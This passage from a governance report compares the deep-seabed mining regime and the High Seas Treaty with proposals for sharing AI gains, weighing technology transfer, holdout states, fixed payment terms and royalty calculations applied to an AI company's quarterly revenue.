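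Other AI papers use the law of the sea for different purposes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion as evidence that the duty to take precautions is becoming customary law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups UNCLOS with aviation and shipping agreements as a source of lessons about safety standards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for AI institutions draw on precedents including civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, health partnerships and arms control.

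Even writers who are sceptical of benefit sharing tend to choose cases other than the deep seabed. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that poorer countries that supply genetic resources usually do not get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, and that most of these countries have been left behind in outer space despite the UN's call to explore it for everyone's benefit. No AI paper appears to have examined Part XI's rules on revenue, technology and the Enterprise in any detail.

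This is understandable, because Gavi and the Global Fund have delivered vaccines and medicines, while the Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute yet. But the health partnerships depend mainly on donations. The Authority would collect money from producers under a treaty, so it is a closer precedent for plans that would require AI companies to pay.

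## What the seabed case shows and does not show about AI

The history of the seabed regime suggests three lessons for anyone who wants to share AI gains. Compulsory technology transfer drives away the states that have the technology. Concessions to a state that is holding out may not win it over. Sharing fails if governments fix the terms before there is anything to share. But there may be little to learn from the case, because nobody has ever made money from deep-seabed mining.

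No one appears to have published any of the four as a claim about AI. Legal scholars have made similar arguments about other treaties, and AI researchers have drawn related lessons from nuclear history. Applying each of the four to AI is an inference from a single case, the seabed regime.

### Compulsory technology transfer

The order of events supports the lesson about compulsory transfer. No major industrial state ratified UNCLOS while the 1982 technology clause stood, and most joined within a few years of its removal.

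Scholars see the same danger in the High Seas Treaty, a 2023 agreement on ocean life in international waters. Humphries (2026), in *Just and enduring benefit sharing*, warns that states with the technology to work there may stay out of its sharing rules if those rules do not suit them. Rometius and Wang, in *Unlocking the global commons*, think it unrealistic to expect states or companies to share advanced biotechnology freely. They add that handing over sophisticated technology does little for a country without the people and infrastructure to use it.

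An equivalent AI treaty would oblige developers to license their best models, or their training methods, to a joint international project. It would probably meet more resistance than the seabed clause did. The Enterprise might have found a willing seller among the dozens of companies that could design a mining system, but very few companies can build the most capable AI models.

However, the technology clause was only one of several American objections. Governments changed the production ceiling, the voting rules and the review conference at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the clause mattered by itself. Industrial states also accepted other compulsory duties. Contractors still have to train people from developing countries, pay royalties, and offer the Authority a second site or a share in a venture.

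The technology clause differed from these duties because a contractor could not predict what it would cost or how long it would last. The evidence therefore fits the narrower conclusion that companies and their governments resist having to equip a competitor on terms they cannot foresee. A duty to sell AI services to poorer countries at a fixed discount would be easier to accept, because the developer would keep its model and know what the discount cost. But those countries would still be customers, whereas developing states in the 1970s wanted to be producers.

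### Concessions to a state that holds out

The concessions developing states made in 1994 did not persuade the United States to join. It helped write the new text but never ratified it. Pecoraro and Shah, in a 2026 brief for the United Nations University, describe companies that now work with non-member states to bypass the Authority.

The same could happen to an AI treaty if most governments weakened it to suit Washington and the Senate then ignored it. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so American negotiators can ask for a concession in good faith and still be unable to deliver anything in return. This history also affects how much other governments will trust American promises about AI because, as Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, they will look at whether the United States has kept its word before. He suggests that it make and keep some smaller commitments on AI benefits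 in the next few years.

The case for the 1994 concessions is that they were meant for other countries as well as the United States. UNCLOS had already received enough ratifications in 1993 to take effect, although the Australian Institute of International Affairs credits the concessions with securing them. But the 1994 Agreement did succeed in building a coalition. The concessions brought in most of the other industrial states, which now pay much of the Authority's budget and could refuse to process nodules mined under American permits.

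Without the main holdout, a useful coalition would be harder to build for AI than for seabed mining. Several countries had companies that could develop a seabed mine, so the regime could lose one of those countries and still include most of the industry. Two countries have roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. If either stayed out, the treaty would not cover a large part of the gains.

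Governments could also write an AI treaty so that its weaker terms apply only once particular frontier states have ratified it. The 1994 Agreement required ratifications from developed mining states, but not from the United States in particular. Naming states would protect the other members from weakening the terms and getting nothing in return, but it would also give each named state a veto over the bargain. The condition could be hard to meet, since governments only just met the looser one in the 1994 Agreement.

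### Terms fixed before the gains exist

The negotiators of 1982 set detailed payments and production limits for an industry that did not develop, and by 1994 governments had dropped nearly all of them. Rometius and Wang make a related argument about marine biotechnology, that charging companies during long and uncertain research may discourage the investment needed to produce any benefits to share.

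But some of the terms that governments fixed in advance have lasted. The ban on appropriating the Area and the duty to share the proceeds both survived the 1994 revision. So did the article 82 payments on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf. These payments follow a short schedule of percentages and do not depend on forecasts of prices or costs, which may be why nobody has needed to rewrite them. No state has yet owed any, though, so they have not really been tested.

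The formula for dividing the money, which the negotiators left for later, has caused at least as much trouble, and the Authority still does not have one. Governments have also put off the hardest decisions about money in the High Seas Treaty, and Krabbe and Wagenaar (2026), in *Ocean justice?*, expect the delay to entrench existing inequalities between states. Supporters of the Windfall Clause likewise want AI companies to commit early, while the profits are still unlikely and the promise costs them little.

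This argument for early commitment works best when nobody knows who will end up paying. That was never true of the seabed, because everyone could see which countries had the mining companies. It is becoming less true of AI every year, because the leading developers are easy to identify and already earn billions of dollars. Much of the advantage of agreeing early has therefore gone.

A rate fixed in advance can also fail when the industry does exist. Under an international treaty on crop genes, companies that develop new varieties from its shared seed collections owe 0.77 per cent of their sales, unless they let others use those varieties for research and breeding. For years the rule brought in nothing, and the treaty's fund had only just received its first compulsory payment when *Using Genomic Sequence Information to Increase Conservation and Sustainable Use* appeared in 2018. Companies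 were selling seeds, but they could avoid the conditions that triggered the charge. For AI, the choice of what triggers a payment is therefore at least as important as when governments agree to it.

### Whether a regime without revenue proves anything

The argument for dismissing the precedent is that low metal prices were probably enough to stop mining in the 1980s, whatever the rules, and the Authority has had no mining revenue to share. The seabed case therefore cannot show whether royalties of a given size drive companies away, whether companies would cheat, or whether the money would do any good.

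The seabed case can still show how governments bargain over gains that most of them will not produce. They had to decide whether to sign, what to demand and what to give up when no seabed mine existed. AI researchers already use failed schemes in this way. Hatz, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and concludes that comparing two technologies can be useful even if they differ a great deal, partly because it can warn people about what will not work.

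One of her main examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It never took effect. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it has the same effect. The seabed case also offers lessons about what states will accept.

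The lack of a formula for sharing seabed revenue has unclear implications for AI. Governments may have failed to agree because sharing is hard even when the sums are small and distant, which would suggest that they will never agree on a formula for AI. Or they may not have tried very hard because so little was at stake. The Authority's finance committee started work on the sharing rules only in 2018, which slightly favours the second explanation.

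### Territory, copies and security

Seabed nodules lie outside any state's jurisdiction, so a miner needs other countries to recognize its ownership of what it lifts. This gave the Authority something valuable to offer. An AI company doesn't need that recognition, because it builds its systems on national territory and its home country's law protects its property. An international AI body would have no permit to withhold unless the states with frontier AI companies gave it that power.

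AI developers are much easier to tax than a mining ship in the middle of the Pacific, because they have offices, bank accounts and customers within some state's jurisdiction. A frontier state could collect a charge through its ordinary tax system, and other countries could tax sales to their own citizens. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that organisations such as the UN are often badly suited to private companies participating directly, and often strongly opposed to it. The International Seabed Authority is an exception because it signs contracts with companies, but it requires a state to sponsor each one. In AI it would be simpler for states to owe the money and recover it from their own companies.

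Location also affects the moral argument. The common heritage principle gives mankind rights in the minerals and a role in managing them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their claim on other grounds, such as human rights and the shared production of knowledge, so it does not depend on where a company builds its systems. But they claim only that everyone should benefit materially, and they treat the right to a say in how the technology is governed as a separate question, so someone could accept their whole argument and still see no need for an AI version of the Authority.

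A second difference is that a miner can sell a ton of nodules only once, whereas software can be copied. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two inventions that others could easily have reproduced. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that the belt has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

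Volvo gave up royalties but could still put the belt in every car it made. A company that shares software can likewise keep using it, so in that respect AI gains should be easier to share than minerals. Running an advanced model is different, because each answer uses computing power that the provider could have sold to someone else. Another drawback of sharing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them once other people have them, whereas the Authority can end a mining contract.

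The security risks are also much greater for AI than for seabed mining. The military concern in 1982 was about a few components, while in AI it is about the main product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

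That order would have interrupted poorer countries' access to those models under any treaty that promised it. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed would face the same problem whenever it relied on a model from a single frontier state. UNCLOS lets a state withhold information to protect its essential security interests. A similar exception in an AI treaty could cover most of what poorer countries want, so money is safer to promise than technology.

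Security can also be a reason to share AI. Justen says the United States might offer, among other things, counter-terrorism support and defences against biological weapons, partly because an attack abroad could spread to America. Dennis and colleagues also expect sharing AI for defensive uses to carry fewer risks than other kinds of sharing. In seabed mining, companies had no comparable reason to want poor countries to have their own mining ships.

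### What other states could withhold

Developing states got generous treaty terms in 1982 because they had things the industrial states wanted. The table lists these with their nearest equivalents in AI. The matches are approximate, and nobody appears to have published this comparison.

| What developing states could withhold in the 1970s | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
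| Votes for a treaty that would give miners a secure title | Votes for an AI treaty | AI companies do not need a title from other states |
| Passage through straits for warships and aircraft | Chips, minerals, and sites and electricity for data centres | Only some states have them |
| Recognition of claims to the seabed | Access to their markets, and protection for AI companies' patents and copyright | Their own citizens and businesses would lose too |

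Supplies are probably the strongest of these, but they favour a few places, such as Taiwan. Justen suggests the United States might offer Taiwan protection and money.

Some AI proposals instead ask states to promise to stay out of part of the industry. The value of that promise depends on what the state would otherwise do. If a country has one chance in a thousand of building a dangerous system, its promise removes only that small risk, and a frontier state will offer little in return. China's promise would be worth far more, so China could demand more for it. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A state that poses no threat cannot bargain on that basis.

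A weak state still controls its own territory. If the leading countries adopted strict safety rules, a developer could move its data centre to a country without them, much as shipowners register their vessels under flags of convenience. Every country could therefore offer to adopt and enforce the rules. This may be the best bargaining position most poor countries have, and it would improve if advanced systems became cheaper to train or if more of them leaked.

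Frontier states might prefer pressure to benefit-sharing. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the Windfall Clause, combines the two. Its members would share benefits to make up for the burden of regulation, and would restrict supplies of essential inputs to non-members. In the 1970s the industrial states' main threat was to mine on their own, which would have left developing states no worse off than before the talks, but losing access to advanced chips would do immediate damage.

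The seabed talks also suggest that poorer states with few AI assets would do better to settle how AI gains are shared in the same treaty as the safety rules, trade terms or access to minerals that frontier states want. Developing states lost much of their influence over seabed mining once the American navy could count on passage through straits without the Law of the Sea treaty.

### The High Seas Treaty and information

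The High Seas Treaty is a better comparison for AI than Part XI in one respect, because it deals with gains from information. The treaty, the third agreement to implement UNCLOS, covers the living things that Part XI leaves out. Companies can use genes from marine organisms in medicines, cosmetics and industrial products. Once a laboratory records a gene's sequence as data, researchers can copy it from a database without going to sea. The treaty's sharing rules apply to both the biological material, which it calls marine genetic resources, and the sequence data.

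The negotiators had the same argument as their predecessors in the 1970s. According to Xu and Jin (2025), in *Benefit sharing of marine genetic resources and intellectual property protection*, the United States, Japan and South Korea wanted marine genetic resources to be free for anyone to use. The Group of 77 and China wanted to apply the common heritage principle. The European Union thought an agreement should not have to wait until this dispute was settled. The final text lists both principles without specifying which one governs the genes. Negotiators on AI could likewise agree on payments without first agreeing on who is entitled to what.

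Harvard University's *Monetary benefit sharing* explains how the payments work:

1. Developed members pay a fixed sum every year into a special fund. Each owes half of what it contributes to the treaty's ordinary budget.
2. Members can later replace this with another method. The options include payments when a product reaches certain milestones, a percentage of sales, and a periodic fee based on several measures of a country's total activity.
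3. If they cannot reach consensus on the new method, three-quarters of those voting can adopt it. A member that needs time to change its laws can delay for up to four years, but must keep making the fixed payments meanwhile.

With 100 members present and voting, 75 could settle the method of sharing, whereas a single objection in the Authority's Council can block the rules on sharing. The three-quarters vote is the clearest improvement on the seabed regime. An AI treaty could copy it, though frontier states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them on money.

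The fixed payments do not depend on tracing, which would be difficult. A drug may draw on thousands of sequences from many databases, and the important discovery may come decades after someone collected the sample. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an earlier treaty, have recognised that tracking all sequence data "is not practical", according to IUCN (2023), a conservation body. *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks* proposes one system for several treaties, which would charge companies a percentage of their total sales of relevant products so that nobody has to work out how much each sequence contributed. The High Seas Treaty still requires scientists to report what they collect and label their data, but for transparency.

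This difficulty is more extreme for AI, because developers train models on huge quantities of text and images, and no one can say how much of an answer came from a particular book or country. A charge on total revenue or total computing power would avoid this problem.

The objection to giving up on tracing is that it lets companies escape responsibility. *Africa’s Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement’s PABS Annex* (2026) describes companies that made billion-dollar products from publicly shared virus sequences, while the countries that supplied them received little. The paper proposes enforceable tracing, although it accepts that no established global model exists for following genetic data out of open databases. Tracing matters more for viruses than for genes from the high seas because a particular country supplied each virus. AI falls somewhere between the two,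 since its training material has identifiable authors but many proposals would share the gains with everyone.

A serious weakness of fixed payments is that they do not depend on the size of the gains. If the treaty's annual budget were $10 million and developed members covered 70 per cent of it, the special fund would receive $3.5 million a year, whether companies earned nothing or billions from marine genes. Krabbe and Wagenaar object that the system lets companies keep appropriating the resources freely and leaves any share of the profits to future decisions. This may matter little for marine genes for a long time, because commercial products have been rare and Harvard University expects any revenue to be decades away. The same design for AI would already leave out very large sums.

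The treaty also does not define "developed" member. China, which has ratified it, counts as a developing state when it applies for reserved areas of the seabed. An AI treaty with the same gap might not require China, one of the two main states in frontier AI, to pay.

The High Seas Treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026. Six countries, including Canada, Germany and Australia, joined in one week in September, bringing the total to 100 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). Japan has joined despite opposing the common heritage principle during the talks. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified (National Law Review, *High Seas Treaty Takes Force*, 2026), even though the treaty does not force companies to sell their technology or charge them anything. This is further reason to doubt that removing the technology clause from the 1982 convention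 could have won the United States over.

Developed members have owed their payments since January, but the money cannot be transferred until the fund has rules and a bank account, according to the University of New South Wales's *BBNJ treaty enters into force* (2026). A preparatory meeting in the spring proposed that a committee of 35 people, including 19 from developing states, draft the fund's governing document. The members' first conference, due on 11 to 22 January 2027, still has to create that committee, and only the second conference can adopt the document. According to the university's *Financing the high seas* (2026), this is expected to take at least another two years. Governments settled who pays and how much before the treaty took effect, but left who can spend the money until afterwards, as they had with the seabed.

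### The 1982 charges applied to an AI company

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Nobody has proposed charging it on the seabed terms, but its results show how much a company's payment would depend on whether a treaty charges revenue or profit. The table applies the seabed regime's annual rates to this one quarter and treats Anthropic's revenue like the value of a miner's metals.

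| Terms | Basis | Payment for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 charge-only scheme, first ten years | 5% of revenue | $850 million |
| 1982 charge-only scheme, later years | 12% of revenue | $2.04 billion |
| 1982 mixed scheme, first period | 2% of revenue, plus a share of net proceeds | $340 million, plus nothing |
| Royalty under discussion for the seabed, later years | 6% of revenue | $1.02 billion |
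| Windfall Clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Nothing |

The $850 million for three months is nearly as much as Bombaka and Tippet expected six seabed mines to pay the Authority in a full year. Divided equally among the Authority's 172 members, the $850 million would come to about $4.9 million each.

The revenue charge would also have raised the company's operating loss to more than $1.4 billion. A share of net proceeds avoids this, because a company that loses money owes nothing. Critics could fairly say that a revenue charge would fall hardest on companies that are still building their business, and might protect larger rivals that can pay it out of profits from other products.

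But the profit figure depends heavily on accounting. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Some of that spending may have gone into developing future models, and the 1982 rules spread development costs over up to ten years. If $2 billion of the quarter's costs had counted as development and the company had deducted only a tenth of that amount, the loss would have become a surplus of about $1.2 billion. At the lowest rate of 35 per cent, the share would have been about $430 million if all of the surplus counted. The seabed rules counted only the part from mining, and no one has worked out the equivalent part for an AI company.

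The result would differ under other measures. The company's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. The 1982 scheme let a miner deduct a loss from its proceeds in the next two years. If an AI treaty used net profit and copied that rule, a charge that cost the company no cash could cancel its payments for some time.

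The 1982 rules also let the miner choose the scheme. An AI company in Anthropic's position would save $510 million in the quarter by choosing the mixed scheme, and could then delay the profit share by continuing to spend on growth. A company that expected very high profits soon would choose the revenue charge. Each company would know its own plans better than the body collecting the money, so a treaty would raise a more predictable income if it did not offer the choice.
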